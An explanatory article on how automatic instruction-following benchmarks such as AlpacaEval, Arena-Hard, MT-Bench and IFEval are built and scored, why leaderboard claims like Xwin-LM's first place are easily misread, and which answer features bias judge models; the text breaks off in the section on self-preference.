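# Benchmark claims about AI models: how automatic alignment benchmarks are built, gamed and misread

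## What does it mean when a model is announced as first on a benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. The models discussed here are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then answer questions or carry out written requests. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Benchmark scores usually appear on a leaderboard, a public list of models ordered by score, and developers often advertise reaching the top of one.

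A short program can mark a multiple-choice question or a sum, because each has one right answer. Nobody can write an answer key for "draft a polite letter to my landlord", because many different letters would be good. Since 2023 many benchmark builders have therefore used a judge model, a second language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. This can be a "scalable and explainable approximation of human preferences" if people use it carefully, according to *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the university research group that set up the best-known human-vote ranking of models.

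Benchmarks of this sort are often labelled "alignment" benchmarks, but the word has two meanings. In benchmark papers, one model is more aligned than another if people, or a judge model standing in for them, prefer its answers. In safety work, a model is aligned if it behaves as its makers intend, honestly and without harm. A high score for the first kind of alignment does not show that a model is safe. AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests that Stanford researchers published in 2023, tests instruction-following, which means doing what a user asks, including any stated constraints. According to the benchmark's own web page, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the test "does not evaluate the safety of any of the models".

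### The Xwin-LM claim

In September 2023, the Xwin-LM family of models took first place on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Its developers, who worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had further trained Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. On the model's download page, *Xwin LM 70B V0.1*, they wrote that it "ranked TOP-1 on AlpacaEval" and was the first to surpass GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on that leaderboard.

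AlpacaEval at that time used GPT-4 as the judge. For each request, the judge compared the answer of the model being tested with that of a fixed baseline, an older OpenAI model called Davinci-003. A model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won. The largest Xwin-LM model, with 70 billion parameters, had a win rate of 95.57%, compared with 95.28% for GPT-4. The developers also had the judge compare the two models' answers directly, and it preferred Xwin-LM's 60.61% of the time.

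The claim holds up as a statement about the score. *Xwin-LM* (Ni, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the developers' own paper, reports that the model kept first place until November 2023. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by an outside team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, reports a wider lead, 95.8% to 91.2%, from a rerun of AlpacaEval with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as judge.

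The original lead over GPT-4 was small. A gap of 0.29 points on 805 requests comes to between two and three requests, and the leaderboard copy in *Reflection-Tuning* (2023) gives GPT-4's win rate a standard error of 0.72 points. The head-to-head figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two other models in the same table also beat GPT-4: Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat, with 51.19%, and the 13-billion-parameter Xwin-LM, with 55.30%. Both trailed GPT-4 when the opponent was Davinci-003, so the order of the models depended on whose answers they faced. The claim to be first to surpass GPT-4 relies on the Davinci-003 comparison, since Llama 2 came out earlier and beat GPT-4 head to head.

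Some readers took the result to mean more than a win rate. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 put a question mark after "beats GPT-4 for the first time" in the headline of *首次击败GPT-4?* (2023) but dropped it in a subheading. The headline also said that the 13-billion-parameter model thrashes ChatGPT. On the model's discussion page, the user 11011Free started a thread titled *恭喜突破GPT-4, 这是开源的胜利*, congratulating the team on surpassing GPT-4 and calling this a victory for open source. A less impressed commenter in the thread wrote that there was no authoritative yardstick at the moment and that every newcomer called itself great.

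Ivison and colleagues put the same models through six tests besides AlpacaEval, and their results show how wrong the broader interpretation was. The table gives the results for Xwin-LM, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 chat model.

| Test | Xwin-LM 70B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate in % | 95.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| MMLU, factual knowledge | 65.0 | 81.4 | 53.2 |
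| GSM8k, mathematical word problems | 65.5 | 95.0 | 9.0 |
| Big Bench Hard, reasoning | 65.6 | 89.1 | 40.3 |
| TydiQA, questions in several languages | 38.2 | 65.2 | 32.1 |
| CodexEval, programming | 66.1 | 87.0 | 33.1 |
| ToxiGen, % toxic output (lower is better) | 12.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Xwin-LM trails GPT-4 on everything except AlpacaEval. The ToxiGen row is relevant to the two meanings of alignment because Xwin-LM, which had the best preference score of the three models, wrote toxic text about twenty times as often as GPT-4. The results in the right-hand column are even odder, since Llama 2 Chat 13B solved 9% of the word problems but scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

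### Where the model stood later

In 2024 the Stanford group revised AlpacaEval because its judge was known to favour long answers. The new version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, and reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows the top of the revised list as of 19 March 2024. GPT-4 is third with 38.1%. Its average answer length, 1,365 characters, identifies it as the same entry that Xwin-LM had overtaken six months earlier. No Xwin-LM model is in the top fifteen, where the lowest win rate is 27.6%.

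The other ranking is Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026. By the spring of 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site. Its operators use the votes to rate each model, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the expected chance that voters will prefer one to the other.

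Xwin-LM is missing from Arena's published lists, including the table that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) printed that December and the file of more than 130 models that connorchenn, in *Upload leaderboard_table_20240716.csv*, added to the leaderboard's repository the following July. The best available clue to how people would have rated it is the Arena score of its closest rival, Tülu 2+DPO 70B, which Ivison and colleagues also built from Llama 2. Tülu scored 95.1% on AlpacaEval, just behind Xwin-LM and ahead of GPT-4. In December 2023, Arena's voters rated it 1105, against 1153 for GPT-4 and 1112 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT. A gap of 48 points means that voters would be expected to prefer GPT-4 about 57% of the time. That is a respectable result for a free model, but it puts Tülu behind GPT-4, the reverse of their order on AlpacaEval. Xwin-LM might have done somewhat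 better or worse with the same voters.

### Four steps from score to quality

A reader who concludes from "first on AlpacaEval" that Xwin-LM is a better assistant than GPT-4 is relying on the test questions, the grader, the choice of which result to publish, and the link between the benchmark and real use. Any one of these can be flawed even if the others are sound.

A benchmark's questions are meant to represent everything that people might ask. AlpacaEval's requests imitate what visitors typed into the public demonstration of Alpaca, an early Stanford model, and Tatsu Lab acknowledges that they are mainly simple instructions. Simple instructions do little to distinguish models that can solve mathematical problems from those that cannot, which is part of the reason Llama 2 Chat 13B could match GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Questions can also leak into training data. Ivison and colleagues had to drop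 TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from their comparisons after finding its questions in a popular training set.

A high score may partly reflect how closely a model resembles the judge. Ni and colleagues report that they first trained Xwin-LM on 6,206 conversations with replies written by GPT-4. They then built a reward model, a program that scores answers during further training, from 239,904 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the answers on the benchmark. They say they deliberately matched annotator and evaluator so that the effects of training would carry over to the test. To explain why models that had learned from GPT-4's answers scored so well, they suggest that the judge may favour models that imitate it. The judge is still useful, since AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, reports that it matched the majority view of human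 annotators on 69.2% of comparisons, while a single human annotator did so on 65.7%.

One of the two sample answers on Xwin-LM's download page illustrates what the judge was choosing between. Asked for the French for "good evening", GPT-4 replies with one line, while Xwin-LM gives the word, explains when people use it, breaks it into its parts and adds a pronunciation guide. Some users would want the extras and others wouldn't.

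Developers also choose which results to publish. Xwin-LM's page included results on four knowledge and reasoning tests, which were good for a free model. But the table compares Xwin-LM with Davinci-003 and other open models and omits GPT-4, the only rival named in the headline. The page gives Xwin-LM 69.6% on MMLU, while Arena's model file lists the original GPT-4 at 86.4%. The two figures may come from slightly different set-ups, but a gap of that size would have changed how the announcement read. Developers also choose which benchmark to lead with. In the same autumn, Ivison and colleagues announced that their Tülu 2+DPO was the best open model on MT-Bench, another test with GPT-4 as the judge. Both teams' claims were correct, but each team led with the benchmark on which its own model ranked first.

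The longest step is from a benchmark rank to real use, and AlpacaEval's makers were more careful about it than the people who quoted the benchmark. Their documentation recommends AlpacaEval as a quick and cheap check during development and warns against using it in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions such as releasing a model, partly because automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Ni and colleagues admit that Xwin-LM "suffers from hallucinations to some extent", meaning that it states false things as fact. A fluent false answer doesn't lower a model's AlpacaEval score unless the judge spots the error.

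### Goodhart's law

These steps become less reliable once people start working to raise the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law (named after the British economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose the best staff at a call centre handle the most calls per hour. As long as the manager only watches that number, it is a fair guide to who is good at the job. If the manager starts paying bonuses for it, staff learn to cut callers short, and the number goes up while the service gets worse.

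Dubois and colleagues describe the same mechanism for benchmarks. They write that length may at first predict fairly well which answer people prefer, but become a worse predictor as model builders optimise against the metric. AlpacaEval's history fits this. Its makers designed it to guide the development of one model, and left the preference for long answers uncorrected because human annotators shared it. When the benchmark became a public contest, it emerged that AI systems could exploit the judge's bias in ways that human biases would probably not allow. After the correction for length, the models that lost the most places were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer a grader prefers. Dubois and colleagues say only that this is consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the bias. It is not evidence of bad faith,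 because a model trained on GPT-4's preferences will pick up whatever GPT-4 favours, whether or not its developers intended it.

### Rankings as advertising

A first place is useful to a developer because it fits in a headline, and the claim can keep appearing after the model is no longer offered. The *Xwin 70B* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, still includes the claim that Xwin-LM ranked "TOP-1 on AlpacaEval", although the same page shows that no provider has served the model since 27 May 2025.

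Claims like this continued after benchmarks began controlling for response length. In June 2024, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* claimed in its subtitle to bring 7-billion-parameter models to "GPT-4 Level". The claim rested on a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, half a point above an even split, which the paper interpreted as "better alignment with human values". The same training lowered the model's score on GSM8k, a set of math word problems.

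The largest companies also advertise their models' rankings in human votes. At a Google event in May 2025, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as first on every LMArena list, ZDNet Korea reports in an article on the work of University of Manchester researcher Sam Hind. Hind argues that such rankings do for AI companies what circulation figures do for newspapers and ratings do for television. He says they measure attention, which draws developers into a race to edge past the current leader and away from real problems. LMArena became a company in April 2025, reached a valuation of 600 million dollars the next month and began selling evaluations to firms in September. Hind's argument is about incentives, and a developer may still top a list by building a better model.

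A model can rank first among only a few models. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, currently ranks IBM's Granite 3.3 8B Base first of four models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 62.7%.

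## How are automatic benchmarks for instruction-following built and scored?

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so benchmark builders need another way to score responses. Researchers in translation and summarisation long relied on counting the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written sample answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) consider such counts ineffective for chat assistants. For example, two good travel articles about Hawaii may share almost no phrases.

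People can grade open answers, but they are slow and expensive. According to *AlpacaEval*'s page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, crowd workers took about ten hours and cost 300 dollars for 1,000 comparisons, while GPT-4 took 24 minutes and cost 13.60 dollars.

Benchmark builders use two methods that are cheaper than human grading. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have a judge model grade the answers. IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit.

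### AlpacaEval 2.0

The 805 requests in AlpacaEval come from five older public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. For privacy reasons, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) could not publish the requests that visitors had typed into the Alpaca demonstration, so in *AlpacaFarm* they combined these sets to get similar ones. They then checked that models ranked in much the same order on this mixture as on the private requests. One request asks for the causes of the Great Depression, and another for Martin Luther King's most famous speech as a chart rap song.

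To enter a model, a developer first has it answer all 805 requests. The benchmark comes with answers to the same requests from the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The scoring program then does the following for each request:

1. It puts the request and both answers into a prompt for the judge model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The answers appear under neutral labels and in random order, because judge models tend to favour whichever answer comes first.
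2. The judge replies with a single label, that of the better answer.
3. The program reads off how probable each label was as the judge's reply. Language models work by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so a close call might come out as 0.55 and an easy one as 0.98.
4. The program records the probability of the label that belongs to the tested model.

The win rate is the average of these probabilities, in percent. If p₁ is the judge's probability that the model's first answer beats the baseline's, p₂ the same for the second, and so on, then

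win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805.

Suppose the test had only four requests and the probabilities were 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5, so the win rate is 50%. The first version of AlpacaEval counted wins instead of averaging probabilities. It would also have given 50% here, for two wins out of four, but counting is more sensitive to close calls. If the 0.6 fell to 0.4, the win rate would drop to 25% by counting and 45% by averaging.

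A win rate of 50% means that, on average, the judge rates the model as good as the baseline. One model might reach it by scoring 0.5 on every request, and another by beating the baseline easily on half of them and losing badly on the rest.

The win rate also depends on the opponent. GPT-4 scored 95.28% against Davinci-003 when Xwin-LM overtook it. In Dubois and colleagues' table for AlpacaEval 2.0, the same GPT-4 entry has a plain win rate of 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. Since March 2024 the leaderboard has shown the length-controlled win rate by default.

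Most leaderboard entries came from developers who ran the test themselves and sent in the results. The maintainers offered to rerun models and mark them as verified only if they were in the top five, because they lacked the resources to check the others.

### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard, which LMSYS released in April 2024, uses harder requests than AlpacaEval's simple ones. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe how they picked these requests from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena.

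The team first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. A clustering program sorted the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. A prompt like "hi" scores close to zero. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and drew two prompts from each. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are well-defined technical problems.

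The selection makes a large difference, because easy or vague prompts give a judge little basis for telling models apart. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared the resulting model rankings with Arena's ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.915 with 250 selected prompts and 0.455 with 250 prompts drawn at random from the same collection. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the models are in the same order in both rankings, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.)

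Arena-Hard's baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt before it compares the model's answer with the baseline's. It then chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better" (LMSYS, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge compares every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so each model gets 1,000 judgments.

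A statistical method for paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these judgments into a score. It gives each AI model a strength s and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The program finds the strengths that best fit all the judgments and reports each model's expected win rate against the baseline. The baseline always scores 50%, and a model one unit stronger would score 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. To estimate how much the score could vary by chance, the program repeats the calculation on 100 random resamples of the judgments and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. Testing one model costs about 20 dollars.

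In LMSYS's first list for its new benchmark, from April 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 37.9 and Tülu 2+DPO 70B scores 15.0. Tülu had scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the original AlpacaEval, which used easier questions, a different baseline and a different judge.

Changing only the judge can change a model's Arena-Hard score. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the score of Yi-34B, a free Chinese model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6. The June 2023 GPT-4 fell from 37.9 to 30.6, putting it behind Yi-34B. Anthropic's own Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8 to 63.6. LMSYS compared individual verdicts and found that Claude 3 Opus rarely called one answer much better than another and was lenient about small mistakes in code and mathematics. GPT-4 Turbo marked answers down heavily if such a mistake led to a wrong result. An Arena-Hard score therefore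 means little unless the developer names the judge.

The scoring formula can also change which model ranks first. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, which copies the project's documentation, has two leaderboards from November 2024, one of them adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. OpenAI's o1-mini leads the unadjusted leaderboard with 92.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads the adjusted one with 86.4.

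### MT-Bench

MT-Bench is older and much smaller. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, the sciences and the humanities. "MT" stands for "multi-turn", because each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

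GPT-4 judges one model's answer at a time, with no baseline model and so no answer order to control for. It is prompted to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, explain its view briefly, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt for the second turn includes the whole conversation, because in early trials GPT-4 had trouble finding the first answer when the two turns were in separate prompts. A model's score is the average of 160 ratings, one for each turn of the 80 questions.

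Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of 20 cases it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so even on problems it could solve when asked directly, apparently because the wrong answers misled it. Telling the judge to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then adding that solution to the grading prompt, cut them to 3. MT-Bench's prompts for mathematics therefore include a reference answer, which serves as an answer key but is written by the judge model itself.

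In the 2023 MT-Bench results, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, scored 6.39. The scale ends at 10, which left little room above GPT-4. Li and colleagues later found that MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of the pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Zheng and colleagues expected ratings on a fixed scale to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes, since a judge rating a single answer has no second answer to compare it with.

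### IFEval and checking by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) scores replies with a simple program instead of a judge. The team, mostly at Google, listed 25 types of constraint that such a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas, a given number of bullet points, a reply entirely in lower case, and a fixed closing phrase. They attached one to three of these to ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay. A language model removed contradictory combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and reworded the rest for variety. The team then checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541 prompts.

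One prompt asks for the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink, in an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word count, and the response passes because it is under the limit. A response that named the wrong builder, left out the year or said only "I don't know" would also pass.

IFEval reports two accuracy scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model met. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met every constraint. If a model gets one prompt with a single constraint and another with three, and misses one of the three, it has met three of four constraints (75%) but fully satisfied only one of two prompts (50%).

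Each figure also has a strict and a loose version. The strict check applies to the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail a response unfairly. For example, if a prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the extra asterisks can make the check fail. The loose check tests the original response and the seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The constraint counts as met if any of the eight passes. This forgives an opening like "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a response that was too long before a line was removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat loose accuracy as a supplement to the strict figure. Their first results were as follows.

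| Accuracy in % | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

An "IFEval score" can therefore mean several things. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four figures. For GPT-4 in the table, that average is 81.3, more than four points above its strict prompt-level score.

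The same paper is also evidence that IFEval measures something other benchmarks don't. Training on a smaller, carefully selected set of examples raised models' scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, where training on the full set worked best.

Anyone can rerun IFEval's checks and get the same result, which no judge model guarantees. But the checks cover only what a rule can express, and rules can make mistakes on tasks less clear-cut than counting words. Arena had this problem with its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. One of its scores used simple rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake. The rules wrongly flagged correct tests and searches that found nothing, and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules with a judge model in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard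 Changelog* (2026).

### How closely judges match people

Unlike a word count, a judge model needs validation. Its builders usually have people and the judge compare the same pairs of answers, then count how often the judge agrees with the people.

AlpacaEval's agreement figures of 69.2% for GPT-4 and 65.7% for a single person come from about 650 pairs of answers, each judged by four crowd workers. AlpacaEval compared each worker's verdict with the most common verdict of the other three, then scored GPT-4 the same way. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so no judge could get close to 100% on this test. Even a rule that always picks the longer answer reaches 62.2%. The 69.2% is for the judge used in the first AlpacaEval. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, the model used in version 2.0, reached 68.1% with a somewhat different prompt.

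Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and used another 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. They showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. Their agreement figure is the chance that the judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict, whereas AlpacaEval measures agreement with a majority.

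| Answers compared | Ties | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | left out | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | counted | 66% | 63% |
| Chatbot Arena | left out | 87% | not measured |
| Chatbot Arena | counted | 64% | not measured |

The claim that AI judges agree with people "over 80%" of the time excludes ties. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. It leaves out the roughly one third in which the judge or the person had no clear favourite. Random verdicts would agree half the time without ties and a third of the time with them. Still, with or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

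Agreement also depended on how similar the compared models were, and ranged from about 70% for similar pairs to close to 100% for very unequal ones. The six models in the MT-Bench study ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. The top models on a leaderboard are usually close together, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models well, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of questions. Builders therefore also compare whole rankings. AlpacaEval's first judge had a rank correlation of 0.97 with crowd workers. That figure covers only nine models, and the benchmark's makers warn that it is unreliable. Later comparisons have used Arena's ranking as the reference. Over 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.98 after controlling for answer length.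 The improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Li and colleagues ran their own comparison with 20 leading models. Arena-Hard had a rank correlation of 0.932 with Arena, length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.919 and MT-Bench 0.899. Each team's benchmark came first in its own paper. The correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval fell from 0.98 in its own paper to 0.919 in Li and colleagues' paper, probably because they used fewer models and those models were closer together in quality.

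The 98.6% in the summary of Li and colleagues' paper comes from a different comparison, which used only votes on difficult English prompts and adjusted both Arena-Hard's scores and Arena's votes for length and formatting.

These correlations depend on the judge. Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena rose to 0.952 when Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but it was 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Meta's Llama 3 70B. A developer who switches to a cheaper or newer judge cannot assume the published figure still applies.

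### What the validation leaves untested

A judge that agrees with people shares their preferences, but people can prefer a wrong answer. AlpacaEval's developers noticed that their crowd workers often favoured length and lists over factual accuracy. They add that 16 workers cannot represent everyone, and that their checks do not establish whether a win rate against a single baseline is a good way to rank models.

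*JudgeBench* (2024) instead tests whether judges can identify the correct answer. Each item pairs a right answer to a difficult question with one that contains a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judge prompt, picked the right answer 56.57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs are deliberately hard, and today's best models would probably do better. But AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 Turbo as their default judge, which is older than GPT-4o.

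The validation also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. AlpacaEval's human comparisons come from 22 models of 2023 or earlier, most of them small research models, and according to its documentation the analysis has not changed since the first version. Arena-Hard contains only single-turn prompts in English, and Li and colleagues say their seven qualities may favour technical prompts. Zheng and colleagues say their study largely neglects safety and merges accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. A model that becomes more creative but less accurate may therefore keep the same score.

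IFEval does not show whether a model that obeys word limits and avoids commas will also follow instructions that no program can check, such as "keep the tone friendly" or "explain your reasoning but don't overdo it".

### Benchmarks and judges in 2026

Researchers still use all four benchmarks, though mostly not to rank the newest commercial models. IFEval seems to have aged best, because its checks don't use a judge that could become outdated. It appears in the paper that averages its four scores and in *MM-IFEval-Pro* (September 2026), which extends the idea to models that work with images. *MM-IFEval-Pro* also lists successors with more varied constraints, including IFBench and ComplexBench, as well as M-IFEval, which adds rules specific to French, Japanese and Spanish.

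The update log in AlpacaEval's documentation ends in March 2024, but some testing software still includes the benchmark. EvalScope, a toolkit for running many benchmarks, runs it with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. It reports the plain win rate without length control, the main correction that AlpacaEval's developers added.

Arena-Hard has two versions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* database preserves results for 72 models on the original 500 prompts, with GPT-4 judging each model's answers against those of the March 2023 GPT-4. Its top entries are models from late 2024. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, an online list of published results for the second version, has an entry from January 2026 and gives OpenAI's o3-mini exactly 50, the score of a baseline. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because each version uses a different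 opponent.

Researchers now use MT-Bench mainly to study judge models. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training better judge models, describes MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as frameworks that established how to evaluate models through human preferences and pairwise comparisons.

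## Which features of an answer sway a judge model, and can they be corrected for?

A judge model is biased if its verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as which answer it reads first. Researchers test for this by changing only one feature of a comparison and counting how often the verdict changes. Most of this work concerns the order of the answers, their formatting and tone, the model that wrote them, and their length.

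### Position

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice and showing each pair of answers to three judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and chose whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, chose the first answer in 75%. The test was hard because the paired answers were very similar, and even people could not always tell them apart.

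The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts differ, as Zheng and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4 with human judges. AlpacaEval randomizes the order instead, which needs only one judgment per pair and lets the errors cancel out over many requests.

Swapping can lower accuracy when one answer is clearly better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried the two-order rule on LLMBar, a test that pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks attractive. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties. On ordinary MT-Bench comparisons, the same rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points for all five judges tested.

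The newest large models show little position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers to 439 questions and counted changed verdicts. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so the team also sent the original prompts twice and subtracted those changes. After this correction, swapping changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4o, and between 1% and 6% for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

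Many evaluations use older or cheaper judges, which still have the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four families of open models and found that swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Random verdicts would reverse half the time, so a higher rate means the judges were often choosing by position instead of content. The rate for Google's Gemma 2 was 78.8%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, reports a preference for the first position in English, Urdu, Norwegian, Hindi and Yoruba, even when the judges were rating truthfulness or safety.

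The bias can also return in new kinds of judge. Lukassen and colleagues focused on typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. A typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per judgment. All eight typed decision models had a position bias, changing between 8 and 24 verdicts per 100 when the answer order was swapped. Two of them, modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, changed 8 and 14 verdicts per 100, compared with 6 for the original model. It is unclear from the study whether the extra training, the missing explanation or something else caused the increase. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the bias but doubles the price.

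### Formatting and tone

Judges also respond to how an answer is formatted. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

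Readers may find formatted text easier to use, in which case the judge models would be right to prefer it. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge model except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The study was small, but the gap is large. Having the judge model reason step by step before its verdict lowered Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60, so most of the bias remained.

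Tone has a strong effect even on the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry solution to a sum about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The rewriting changed 29 to 38 of 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges, about as many as for GPT-4o (30). Almost all the changed verdicts went against the emotional answer.

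Marking down an angry answer to a sum may not be a mistake, since many people would do the same and the rewriting may have made the answers less clear. It is also unclear whether the judges were wrong to react to invented references. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers that contained them, while the 2026 judges marked them down, and when the invented reference was on the better answer, between 26 and 35 of 100 verdicts changed. Some of the references were implausible, so a sensible reader might have marked those answers down too. Lukassen and colleagues say that only tests with real citations could settle this.

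### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be the best. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges favoured other models too, so the team concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the bias was real.

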